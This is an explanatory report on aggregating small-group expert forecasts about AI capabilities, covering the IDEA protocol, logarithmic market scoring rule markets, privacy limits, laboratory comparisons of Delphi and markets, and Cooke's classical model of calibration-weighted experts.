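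To estimate a quantity, each expert gives, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how things might turn out differently before they commit to a best guess. The organiser asks for a confidence of at least 50%, because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which people rarely believe.

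The ranges are hard to compare if one expert is 60% confident and another is certain. The analyst therefore rescales them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

Rescaled lowest = B − (B − L) × S/C

Rescaled highest = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here L, U and B are the expert's lowest value, highest value and best guess, C is their stated confidence, and S is the common confidence level. Suppose two experts estimate the number of months until a model first passes a certain test, and the analyst rescales both ranges to 80% confidence.

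| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | Rescaled range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 6 | 12 | 30 | 60% | 4 to 36 |
| Second expert | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100% | 12 to 28 |
| Group average | | 16 | | | 8 to 32 |

The first expert's range widens by a third, because 80 divided by 60 is 1.33, and the second expert's range shrinks by a fifth. The analyst then averages the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which asking experts for a confidence level and then adjusting their ranges to 80% made them less overconfident than asking everyone for an 80% range directly.

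The formula is only a convenience, and it makes the first expert's range too narrow if their uncertainty follows a bell curve, because an 80% range would then be 1.52 times as wide as a 60% range. Experts see the rescaled range after the first round and can correct it in the second. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the three numbers performed worse than combining whole probability distributions in two large studies, but they keep it because participants understand it easily. For quantities that can span several orders of magnitude, an organiser should fit distributions instead.

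Panellists estimate a probability in only three steps, giving their lowest, highest and best guesses. The protocol drops the confidence question because few people can say how confident they are in a probability. The evaluator who said 15% on the five-person panel might answer 5%, 40% and 15%, and the organiser would then know that the evaluator could be persuaded to change this forecast.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues illustrate the protocol with estimates of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one guessed 0.5 or less, but the remaining expert guessed so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, only three people changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. The first-round median was already no higher than 0.5, so the discussion mostly corrected an error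 caused by averaging. But discussion can also reveal whether an outlier has misread the question or has seen evidence that everyone else lacks, which a median can't do.

The IDEA protocol doesn't require experts to reach consensus, which is meant to reduce the pressure to conform. Experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, then make their second estimates privately. The final report shows every expert's estimate alongside the average. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) criticise international bodies on climate and endangered species for asking expert groups to reach consensus without advising them how to do so safely. In their own study of the reef, 76 people in eight groups answered 14 questions without having to agree.

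This removes the requirement to agree, but people may still be tempted to move toward the group's average because they see it before they estimate again. An organiser can ask each person who changes an estimate which fact or argument led them to change it. If nobody can name one, the increased agreement should not add confidence in the forecast.

Preparing an IDEA exercise takes two weeks to four months, and a single group then needs two to six weeks to answer at most 20 to 30 questions. A cyber risk model that needs 150 estimates from each expert would require several exercises or several groups, and five informed experts are too few to split into groups.

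### Why ordinary trading fails in a small group

A market seems to avoid some of these problems. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model with the stated capability exists within a year. The contract is worth 60 cents to someone who thinks this is 60% likely. An employee of company A can buy it without explaining why, and loses money if they are wrong.

With five traders, though, a trader may find nobody to trade with. Company B's employee might offer to sell at 40 cents in March and withdraw the offer in April, while company A's employee doesn't look at the market until June.

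Fear of better-informed traders is a deeper problem. Suppose an outside evaluator believes 20% and sees an offer to buy at 36 cents. Selling appears to earn 16 cents a share. But in such a small group, the buyer is probably someone at company A, and the evaluator should consider what that person may have seen. If doing so raises the evaluator's estimate above 36%, the sale no longer makes sense. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this argument, often called the no-trade theorem. It shows that private information alone won't lead rational traders to trade if they start from the same prior and have no other reason to trade, such as insuring themselves against a loss.

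In large markets, informed traders can profit from the many people who trade for insurance or entertainment, or because they are overconfident. A market of five specialists has almost no such people, so the money to reward informed traders has to come from somewhere else.

### A market maker with a limited loss

The economist Robin Hanson's solution is a market maker, an automatic trader that always quotes a price and can lose only a limited amount of money. The organiser provides that money, in effect paying for information.

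The market maker sells Yes shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and No shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Let y and n be the numbers of each that traders hold. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule sets prices through a cost function:

C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader who buys shares pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The organiser chooses b, and a larger b means that a trader must buy more shares to move the price by a given amount. The price of a tiny purchase of Yes shares is the rate at which C rises with y:

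Price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The price of Yes is always between 0 and 1, and the prices of Yes and No add up to 1, so the price of Yes can be read as a probability. Before anyone trades, y and n are both zero and the price is 50%. Buying Yes raises it and buying No lowers it. A trader who ignores later trades does best by buying until the price equals the probability they believe, because every share up to that point costs less than they think it is worth.

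The most the market maker can lose follows from the cost function. C starts at b ln 2, so by the end traders have paid C(y, n) − b ln 2 in total. If the event happens, the market maker owes y dollars and its loss is:

Loss = y − C(y, n) + b ln 2

C(y, n) is always greater than y, because the logarithm contains e^(n/b) as well as e^(y/b). The loss is therefore less than b ln 2, or about 0.69b. If the event doesn't happen, the same argument holds with n in place of y. With b = $100, the organiser can lose at most about $69, however many people trade and however much they know.

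The organiser's maximum loss is higher if the market opens away from 50%. If the opening price is p and the event happens, the loss can approach b ln(1/p). With b = $100, that is $230 for an opening price of 10% and $461 for 1%. Markets on rare catastrophes therefore have a higher maximum loss, although the organiser would seldom have to pay it.

### What an insider would earn

Suppose the price stands at 36%, the average of the five-person panel, and the employee who believes 60% decides to trade with b = $100. Some algebra on the two formulas gives what a trader pays and gets for raising the price from p to q:

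Shares bought = b ln[q/(1 − q)] − b ln[p/(1 − p)]

Cost = b ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

To raise the price from 36% to 60%, the employee buys about 98 shares, which cost 100 × ln(0.64/0.40), or about $47. If the capability appears, the shares pay $98 and the employee makes $51. If it doesn't, the employee loses the $47. If the probability is 60%, the expected gain is 0.6 × $51 − 0.4 × $47, or about $12.

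The employee expects to gain only about $12 from trading. If being caught would cost them $300,000 in salary and shares, a 1 in 25,000 chance of being caught would cancel that gain. An organiser could multiply all the amounts by a thousand, so that b is $100,000, the employee expects to gain about $12,000 and the organiser can lose at most about $69,000. But then the organiser would be paying people to breach confidentiality, and the employee would have to put up $47,000. Getting the company's permission for its staff to trade would be far better, because it would remove the penalty and a modest subsidy would be enough.

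The market maker pays for changes in the price, so unlike a simple average, it doesn't automatically count the same evidence twice. If company A's second employee has seen the same result as the first, they will find the price already at 60% and have nothing to gain by reporting the result again.

But this depends on traders learning from the price. Suppose the five panellists trade in the order in which they appear in the table, and each moves the price to their own first estimate. The price goes to 60%, 55%, 30%, 20% and then 15%. If they trade in the reverse order, it ends at 60%. When traders ignore each other, the final price is just the last trader's estimate, which is worse than an average. When they learn from each other, the price can beat an average. Suppose it starts at 10% and the first of the two insiders with independent results moves it to 25%. The second sees this, knows that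 the results are separate, and moves it to 50%. To do so, the second insider has to guess the reason for the first trade, which a Delphi panellist could have been told.

### When informed traders wait or bluff

A trader who can trade only once does best by moving the price to their honest belief, but one who can trade again later may do better by hiding what they know. In 2010 Yiling Chen and co-authors showed that, under Hanson's rule, whether hiding information helps depends on how the traders' pieces of evidence are related.

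Suppose the traders' signals are independent given the outcome, as with two separate tests of the same capability. Then the only equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no trader gains by changing strategy alone) is for all traders to reveal everything they know at the first opportunity. The information in their signals partly overlaps, so a trader who waits lets another trader collect part of the profit.

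Traders have a reason to wait when their pieces of evidence are worth more together than separately. Suppose a capability will appear only if a new algorithm at company A and a new chip at company B both work, and each has an independent 50% chance. The market opens at 25%. An employee of company A learns that the algorithm works and now believes the probability is 50%. With b = $100, raising the price to 50% immediately has an expected gain of about $14. If the employee waits and company B's insider trades first, the price will move to 50% if the chip works or to zero if it doesn't. If the chip works, the employee can make $69 by moving the price from 50% to 100%, so the expected gain from going second is about $35. Both insiders would prefer to go second, so the price may stay at 25% even though their combined information would settle the question.

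Traders can also bluff. Under Hanson's rule, pushing the price down and straight back up costs nothing, so a trader loses no money on a false signal if nobody reacts to it. Suppose the employee who believes the probability is 60% first pushes the price down from 36% to 20%, and others take this as bad news and push it to 10%. The employee then buys until the price is 60%. The expected gain is about $49, compared with $12 for honest trading. Sensible traders would suspect such tricks and so would respond less to honest trades too.

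Chen and co-authors show that, with signals like those in the chip example and no final round, no equilibrium reveals all the information in finite time. They propose shrinking the payoffs of later trades, so that waiting costs traders money. In a group of five, the organiser can more simply let each person trade once, in a fixed order. This prevents people from waiting or bluffing, but also from responding to later evidence.

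### Hiding who traded

If the price in a five-person market jumps from 36% to 60%, everyone can guess that company A has good news, and company A can guess which employee leaked it. The organiser could hide individual trades by adding random noise to the displayed price. The usual standard is differential privacy, under which one person's trade can change the probability of anything an observer sees by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy level.

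Rachel Cummings, David Pennock and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan showed in 2016 that, under general conditions, a market maker that uses a cost function can't combine a limit on the organiser's loss with differential privacy unless the privacy guarantee weakens very quickly as trades accumulate. Protecting privacy means deliberately adding noise to the displayed price, and anyone who corrects the resulting error profits at the organiser's expense. More trades need more noise, so the losses keep adding up.

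Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner replied in 2018 with a design that has both privacy and a bounded subsidy. They charge a small fee on each trade, which helps pay for the noise, and start with a small market that grows as more people take part. The design resolves the theoretical objection, but it suits markets with very many traders.

With only five traders, no market design can protect each trader and also produce a price that is very informative. If one trade can change the probability of any displayed price by a factor of at most e^0.1, then all five together can change it by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. For an observer who starts at 20% and has no other evidence, the price can then never raise that estimate above 29%, even if all five traders know that the capability already exists. The practical alternative is to restrict who sees the price, for example to a regulator and the traders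 themselves under a confidentiality agreement.

### Who would pay

The 2026 proposal *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* asks AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropic donors to fund markets on AI's economic effects. It argues that few people have a strong financial reason to make detailed forecasts, and that markets don't start by themselves. A market with few traders has noisy prices and wide gaps between buying and selling offers, which keep other traders away. Long contracts also tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a trader who locks up a dollar for five years gives up about 22 cents.

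A funder could act as the counterparty, risking its own money whether traders buy or sell a contract. The proposal's preferred option is sponsorship, in which the funder pays other people to post offers that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. The traders who set the price still risk their own money, unlike the economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute paid to take part in its AI survey. Nobody yet knows how large a sponsorship would have to be, and the proposal calls for experiments to find out.

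Most of the suggested contracts concern employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wage figures for about 830 occupations. Other contracts would cover AI capabilities, such as scores on a named benchmark. In this view, a good contract has an outcome anyone can check, data that someone will keep publishing in the same form, a quantity too large for a trader to manipulate, and enough public interest to attract trading.

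Questions about unreleased models mostly fail these tests. The proposal rules out contracts that depend on one company's voluntary disclosures, and a few employees could change the outcome by delaying a test or a release. Sponsored public markets are therefore better suited to forecasting AI's effects on the economy, which thousands of people know something about, than the capabilities of a company's next model. A reader commented on the proposal that a few sponsors with similar views could produce a price that implies high confidence but contains little new information.

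A company that wanted to know what its own staff expect would need much less money. It could run a market maker internally, with a referee who can see the test results, and let employees trade without breaching confidentiality. With b = $1,000 and a starting price of 50%, each question would cost the company at most $693, and the employee in the earlier example would expect to gain about $120. Outsiders would learn nothing from the price unless the company chose to disclose it or a regulator required it to.

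## Controlled experiments with small groups

Whether a few informed people would forecast better as a panel or as a market depends on how they behave, so the question can't be settled by theory. In a laboratory, experimenters can give each participant a known piece of evidence, calculate what someone who had seen all the evidence would forecast, and measure how close each method comes to it.

### Four methods with three people

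*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) tested groups of three Caltech students. The simple task used two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and another that did so 40% of the time. The experimenters picked one at random without revealing which. Each student privately saw two to four flips, and the group then forecast the next one.

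The complex task flipped three coins together, so there were eight possible results. One coin landed heads 20% of the time and the other two 40%, and one of those two matched the first coin on two flips in three. The students saw three, five or seven flips of all three coins without knowing which was which, so they had to identify the coins partly from how their results were related. Steps in a risk model can depend on one another in a similar way.

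Each group used two of four methods. In a double auction, students traded contracts with each other, as on a stock exchange. In pari-mutuel betting, the racetrack system, the holders of winning tickets shared the pot. The third method was Hanson's market maker. The fourth was an iterated poll, a simple form of Delphi. Students announced probabilities five times, saw the group's average after each round, and were all paid according to the accuracy of the final average.

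The error in the table is the distance between the group's forecast and the full-information forecast (the square root of the summed squared differences), so zero means the two forecasts match. Errors cannot be compared between the two tasks.

| Method | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Forecast moved the wrong way, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 13 of 32 periods |
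| Market maker | 0.419 | 0.527 | 7 of 32 |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 7 of 23 (nobody bet in the other 9) |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 3 of 32 |

On the simple task, the double auction and the poll practically tied. On the complex task, the poll clearly beat the double auction and the pari-mutuel, but its lead over the market maker could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). The version published in 2010, *Prediction Markets*, also reports that the poll outperformed the double auction when information was complex. The methods that did worst were those in which participants could win only each other's money, so the finding is narrower than "panels beat markets".

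Limited attention was part of the problem. With eight contracts to watch, students in the double auction made 2.6 trades a minute, down from 5.0 on the simple task. They even mispriced the contract for three tails, although its probability was 32% whichever coin was which, so anyone could have worked out the right price from the rules. Incentives also mattered. Healy and colleagues counted 14 people in the double auction who moved away from the full-information forecast and later back towards it, which may have been bluffing. They counted only 3 in the poll, where nobody could profit from misleading the others. The poll also reduced the effect of individual mistakes by averaging reports, whereas a market maker's forecast is simply the last trader's report. On the complex task, the poll's last individual report was worse than average in 21 periods, but the group's forecast was worse than average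 in only 8.

None of the methods did well in absolute terms. On the complex task, a statistician who knew the rules but saw no flips would have beaten the poll in about 69% of periods and the double auction in all of them. The sample was also small, with four groups of three students per method on each task. The groups stayed together, so one confused student could affect a quarter of a method's results.

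Larger markets can pool scattered evidence, though less dependably than economists long assumed. In a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, an asset's value depended on whether the state of the world was X, Y or Z. If it was Z, half the traders learned that it wasn't X and the other half that it wasn't Y, so together they had the answer. Prices reached the right value in two of the three market designs. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated those two designs with 144 students and could not reproduce the result. They succeeded only when each state had its own contract and every contract was worth the same to every trader. Most prediction markets have both features. The double auction with three students had them too, which suggests that they don't make up for a lack of traders.

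### Questions on which nobody has special knowledge

The coin experiments gave each person different evidence, whereas Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, gave everyone the same evidence. They put 227 students into 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, and asked them to estimate ten percentages taken from almanacs, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. Eleven groups used each of the four methods. In a nominal group, members estimate alone, talk, and then estimate alone again, much as in the IDEA protocol.

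| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The differences were not statistically significant overall. On single questions, Delphi beat meetings twice and meetings beat markets three times, with no results in the opposite direction. Only Delphi did significantly better than a simple average of the members' prior beliefs. Eight specialists, including Hanson, had ranked the methods in advance, placing Delphi first but markets second. Most of them were chosen for their experience with prediction markets.

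Graefe and Armstrong suspect that the markets suffered because traders could not explain their trades. The students also found trading by far the hardest method to take part in. The prizes may also have contributed. The three best traders in each market won money, which gave traders who were behind a reason to gamble, while Delphi groups shared a prize for their collective accuracy.

The result may be weak evidence about panels whose members hold different evidence. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, describes markets as most useful when several members had valid information. It also reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which markets and Delphi did equally well.

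### Delphi's record against averages and meetings

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) compiles the most complete count of Delphi experiments. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties.

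Those scores somewhat overstate the method's advantage. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a later chapter by Rowe and Wright (2001), reports that only five of the twelve winning studies found a significant improvement between rounds, and two of those may have analysed the same data. The other seven found an improvement that was too small to be significant or that appeared only under some conditions. When Graefe and Armstrong left out two papers that didn't measure accuracy on numerical questions, the score against discussion fell to three to one with two ties. A tally of wins also doesn't show how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright concede that the gain may not always justify the time and expense.

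Most of these experiments used students, who usually answered almanac questions and saw only the group's average between rounds. Rowe and Wright argue that this tests an unrepresentative version of Delphi. A student who has no idea how wide Jupiter is will sensibly move towards the average, even though the other students are guessing too. In one of the few studies with working adults, panels of computer company staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and *less* accurate on other questions. Another study found that Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. If that holds generally, a panel may help more with forecasting when a capability will arrive than with estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

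The experiments also offer evidence on whether panellists converge without learning anything. In a 1996 study by Rowe and Wright, some panellists saw the others' reasons, some saw only averages, and some simply estimated again. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. The bigger changes in the other conditions did not tend to improve accuracy. Panellists who were more accurate at the start also moved less, so convergence improved the average. Organisers should therefore circulate everyone's reasons, as Rowe and Wright recommend, including those of people in the middle of the range, who may have reached similar numbers in different ways.

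A small pool of experts is not in itself an obstacle to accurate forecasting. One study compared panels of five, seven, nine and eleven people, and another compared groups of three, seven and eleven. Neither found a clear difference in accuracy.

### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion should be most valuable when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists test this with hidden profiles, which are problems where the evidence everyone shares points to the wrong answer and only the combined evidence points to the right one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates:

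| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| What each judge sees | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| What the three know together | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Three judges are choosing between candidates A and B. All three have seen the same three weaknesses of A and the same three strengths of B, but each has seen a different two of A's six strengths. Every judge initially prefers B, so voting or averaging their ratings picks B, even though A is the better candidate.

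Discussion rarely fixes this. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises a 2012 analysis by Lu and colleagues, which combined 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Members bring up and repeat what everyone already knows. Larger groups typically talk for longer and spend a larger share of the discussion on common knowledge.

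Sharing all the facts may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals part of the evidence, then a transcript of a discussion that revealed all of it. They rarely found the right answer, even with no group to pressure them. As the title suggests, people judge new information by whether it fits what they already prefer.

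This is a problem for Delphi and the IDEA protocol, because a private first estimate gives people a position to defend. An organiser could ask each expert to list their evidence with the first estimate and mark the items they think nobody else has, then open the discussion with those. Hidden-profile tasks are designed to mislead the group, so the factor of eight overstates how much an ordinary panel loses. They are still the closest laboratory parallel to a panel in which one employee has seen an alarming test result and four colleagues have read the same reassuring papers.

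### Correcting for shared evidence and attitudes to risk

An organiser can collect separate reports and combine them by formula instead of relying on discussion. Hewlett-Packard researchers tried this with groups of 8 to 13 Stanford students, as reported in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001). The experimenters secretly chose one of ten letters and filled an urn with three balls for that letter and one for each of the other nine. Each student saw a few draws. A single ball triples the odds on its letter, raising the probability from 10% to 25%, as each confidential result did for the two insiders who said 25%.

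Students then spread 100 tickets over the ten letters and earned more the more tickets they had put on the right one. Because every letter started out equally likely and nobody's draws overlapped, the correct way to pool the reports was to multiply them:

Pooled probability of a letter ∝ p₁^β₁ × p₂^β₂ × … × pₙ^βₙ

Here pᵢ is the share of tickets that student i put on the letter, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The exponent βᵢ corrects for attitude to risk. Cautious people spread their tickets too evenly, so they get an exponent above 1, which makes their reported probabilities more extreme. The researchers estimated each student's exponent from their trades in an earlier market.

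The follow-up, *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2002), let several students see the same draw, so multiplying their probabilities counted that draw several times. To correct for this, the researchers also asked students to report the probabilities implied by what everybody knew, and paid them for matching another student's answer. They divided each student's own probability by this second report before multiplying.

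The table shows each method's error, averaged over five sessions, as a percentage of the error from giving every letter a 10% probability. Error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a forecast equals the full-information one.

| Method | All evidence private | Some evidence shared |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 70% | 64% |
| Best individual | 61% | 68% |
| Reports multiplied, adjusted for risk | 23% | 126% |
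| Same, corrected with students' reports of what is shared | | 56% |
| Same, corrected with the evidence actually shared | | 27% |

When students had private evidence, multiplying did far better than the market or the best student. Nearly all of the improvement came from the multiplication rather than the adjustment for risk. The adjustment helped a great deal in one session, but over the other four the average error was the same with or without it, so an organiser with little time could skip it.

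Shared evidence was much more damaging. In three of the five sessions, one or two shared draws made the multiplied forecast worse than having no information. The market, which doesn't multiply anything, was about as accurate as before. These results support the earlier warning against extremizing when the overlap in evidence is unknown.

The corrected version also tests asking experts what they would say from published evidence alone. It beat the best individual in all five sessions and the market in four, so the question is worth asking. But knowing which evidence the experts actually shared cut the error by a further half. Organisers should therefore find out which experts have seen the same test results, and use the experts' own estimates of the overlap only where confidentiality prevents this.

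### Forecasting which studies will replicate

Replication projects offer a more natural test than coins and urns. Researchers forecast whether a published finding will hold up when somebody repeats the study, and their forecasts are later checked against the result. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pools four such projects in the social and behavioural sciences. Prediction markets were right about 73% of 103 replications. Market prices correlated with the outcomes only slightly more strongly than the plain average of survey answers did (0.58 versus 0.56).

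DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, later paid for a larger comparison. In its SCORE programme, one team ran surveys and markets and another ran groups under the IDEA protocol, on the same 3,000 published papers. *repliCATS-SCORE* collects the data from the five IDEA studies, run between 2019 and 2022. This subject lacks direct comparisons between real researchers on real questions, but replications are expensive, and only 37 were available to grade both approaches. On 37 outcomes, a lead of four correct calls, or eleven percentage points, could easily be luck.

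Predicting replication was still difficult after structured discussion. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), groups judged 100 claims and the researchers then replicated 29 of them. Experienced participants had an average accuracy of 0.57 after talking to their peers. Beginners changed their estimates and confidence more than experienced participants did, which is appropriate if they had more to learn. The 0.57 accuracy can't be compared with the markets' 73%, because the claims were different and may have been harder.

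### Experts with secrets, jobs and other things to do

In the urn experiments, everyone knew how strongly each ball counted as evidence. On an AI panel, two experts can look at the same internal test result and disagree about whether it doubles the odds of a successful attack or hardly changes them. Formulas that multiply reports are therefore riskier on such a panel than in the laboratory, since they would compound those disagreements along with the evidence. Multiplication's advantage over plain averages probably doesn't carry over. Counting shared evidence twice would probably still do harm, because employees of one company share far more evidence than a draw or two.

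The iterated poll worked partly because it paid every member promptly for the accuracy of the group's forecast. Outcomes on AI questions often come too late for prompt payment, and the poll's cost of about 35 cents per student per period is tiny compared with the value of an employee's shares. Employees would need another incentive to be candid, such as their employer's written permission to speak.

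These experiments may understate how well both markets and Delphi can perform. The market traders were novices, and people who trade regularly might make fewer mistakes. Most of the Delphi panels consisted of students who never saw the reasons behind one another's estimates. It is unclear which method was at the greater disadvantage.

Lack of attention would be a bigger problem with AI experts. Three students with nothing else to do could not keep eight prices consistent. A cyber risk model with 150 quantities to estimate would need hundreds of contracts, and its five traders would have full-time jobs. Of the two methods, only a panel is practical for a model of that size. A market among so few people makes sense, if at all, for one or two yes-or-no questions with a market maker, and even then the laboratory experiments give no reason to expect it to beat a poll.

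## Weighting experts by test questions, and re-scored past panels

The poll and the Delphi panels in these experiments weighted every member equally. An organiser can instead try to find out who judges best and give them more weight. Performance weighting does this with test questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the organiser knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. Its best-known form is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed at Delft University of Technology from the late 1980s.

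### Three numbers per question

Experts answer the test questions in the same form as the target questions, which are the ones the organiser needs answered. For each unknown quantity, they give a 5% quantile (the value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below), a 50% quantile, or median, and a 95% quantile. Suppose a test question asks what percentage of a benchmark's tasks an unreleased model solved. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 sees a 5% chance that the result was below 40%, a 45% chance that it was between 40% and 50%, a 45% chance that it was between 50% and 60%, and a 5% chance that it was above 60%.

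Every answer therefore divides the possible results into four bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts how many of the N true values fell in each bin and divides the counts n₁ to n₄ by N to get the shares s₁ to s₄. If the expert is well calibrated, these shares should be close to p.

### The calibration score

If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, the chance of any particular sequence of bins is p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × p₃^n₃ × p₄^n₄. The probabilities that fit the results best are the observed shares themselves, which would give the same sequence a chance of s₁^n₁ × s₂^n₂ × s₃^n₃ × s₄^n₄. Dividing the second chance by the first and taking the logarithm gives N·I(s, p), where:

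I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I(s, p) is zero when the shares match p exactly, and it grows as they diverge. (An empty bin adds nothing.) For a well-calibrated expert who answers many questions, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because three of the shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the chance that such an expert would do at least this badly:

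Calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s, p))

If, over ten questions, one true value falls in each of an expert's outer bins and four fall in each middle bin, then 2N·I(s, p) = 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89. A chi-squared value is at least that large 83% of the time.

| True values in the four bins | 2N·I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
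| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require exactly half a true value in each outer bin, which is impossible. The expert in the bottom row gave 90% ranges that missed the true value six times out of ten.

### The information score, the cut-off and the weights

An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be of any use, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and, for a test question, the true value, and then extends it by a tenth at each end. For percentages, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. The analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin and compares the result with a flat distribution over the whole interval:

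Information score = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the interval that the four bins cover. The expert who answered 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, roughly double the 0.55 of an expert who answered 30, 50 and 70, a range twice as wide. An expert's overall information score is the average across the test questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score falls below a cut-off α, in which case the weight is zero:

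Weight ∝ calibration score × information score, if calibration score ≥ α

The cut-off is there to keep experts honest. Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that, with a cut-off, experts who answer many questions get their highest expected weight only by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't determine where to set the cut-off, so the analyst treats the weighted average of the experts' distributions as another expert, scores it on the test questions, and picks the cut-off that gives this average the highest product of calibration and information. In a common variant, the analyst uses each expert's information score on the question at hand, so experts who give a wide range on a question get less weight on it.

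### How weight collects on one or two people

The model works with quantities, so the five-person panel now estimates how many months will pass before any AI model has the capability. The probability each person assigns to less than twelve months is their probability that the capability will exist within a year, and equal weighting still gives 36%. Suppose the five also answer ten test questions.

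| Forecaster | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight | Probability within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first employee | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 60% |
| Company A, second employee | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Company B, employee | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 28% | 30% |
| First outside evaluator | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 60% | 20% |
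| Second outside evaluator | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 0.8% | 15% |

The weighted forecast is 27%, and two of the five people hold 88% of the weight. Company A's first employee gave the narrowest ranges, but that only doubles their calibration score, which is more than 400 times lower than the first evaluator's. If the analyst raises the cut-off until only the best-calibrated person is left, the forecast falls to 20%.

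Real panels behave similarly. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, collected 45 panels, and in 15 of them a single expert received all the weight. This happened because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. The best and worst calibration scores on a panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. The information scores of 322 experts in the Delft collection all lay between 0.25 and 3.81.

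Some clients dislike giving an expert zero weight. Cooke and Goossens tell them that the other experts have already contributed that person's knowledge. That may be true when twenty people have read the same literature, but it is doubtful when the expert is an employee who has seen a confidential test result. This is because the model measures how well people answered the test questions, not what they alone know.

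### What ten questions can distinguish

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example in which two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except for four medians, which one expert gets exactly right. The model counts a true value that equals the median as falling in the bin below it, so this expert's bin counts are 1, 6, 2, 1 and the other's are 1, 4, 4, 1. The more accurate expert scores 0.39 and the less accurate one 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that any score above about 0.05 is good and that analysts shouldn't read much into differences between good scores. But the model uses the scores as weights, so those differences still affect how much each expert's answers count.

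A single answer can also change how the experts rank. If one true value had fallen just below the first evaluator's stated range instead of above the median, that evaluator's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31, below that of company B's employee. With a cut-off that keeps only the best-calibrated person, the panel's forecast would then have risen from 20% to 30%.

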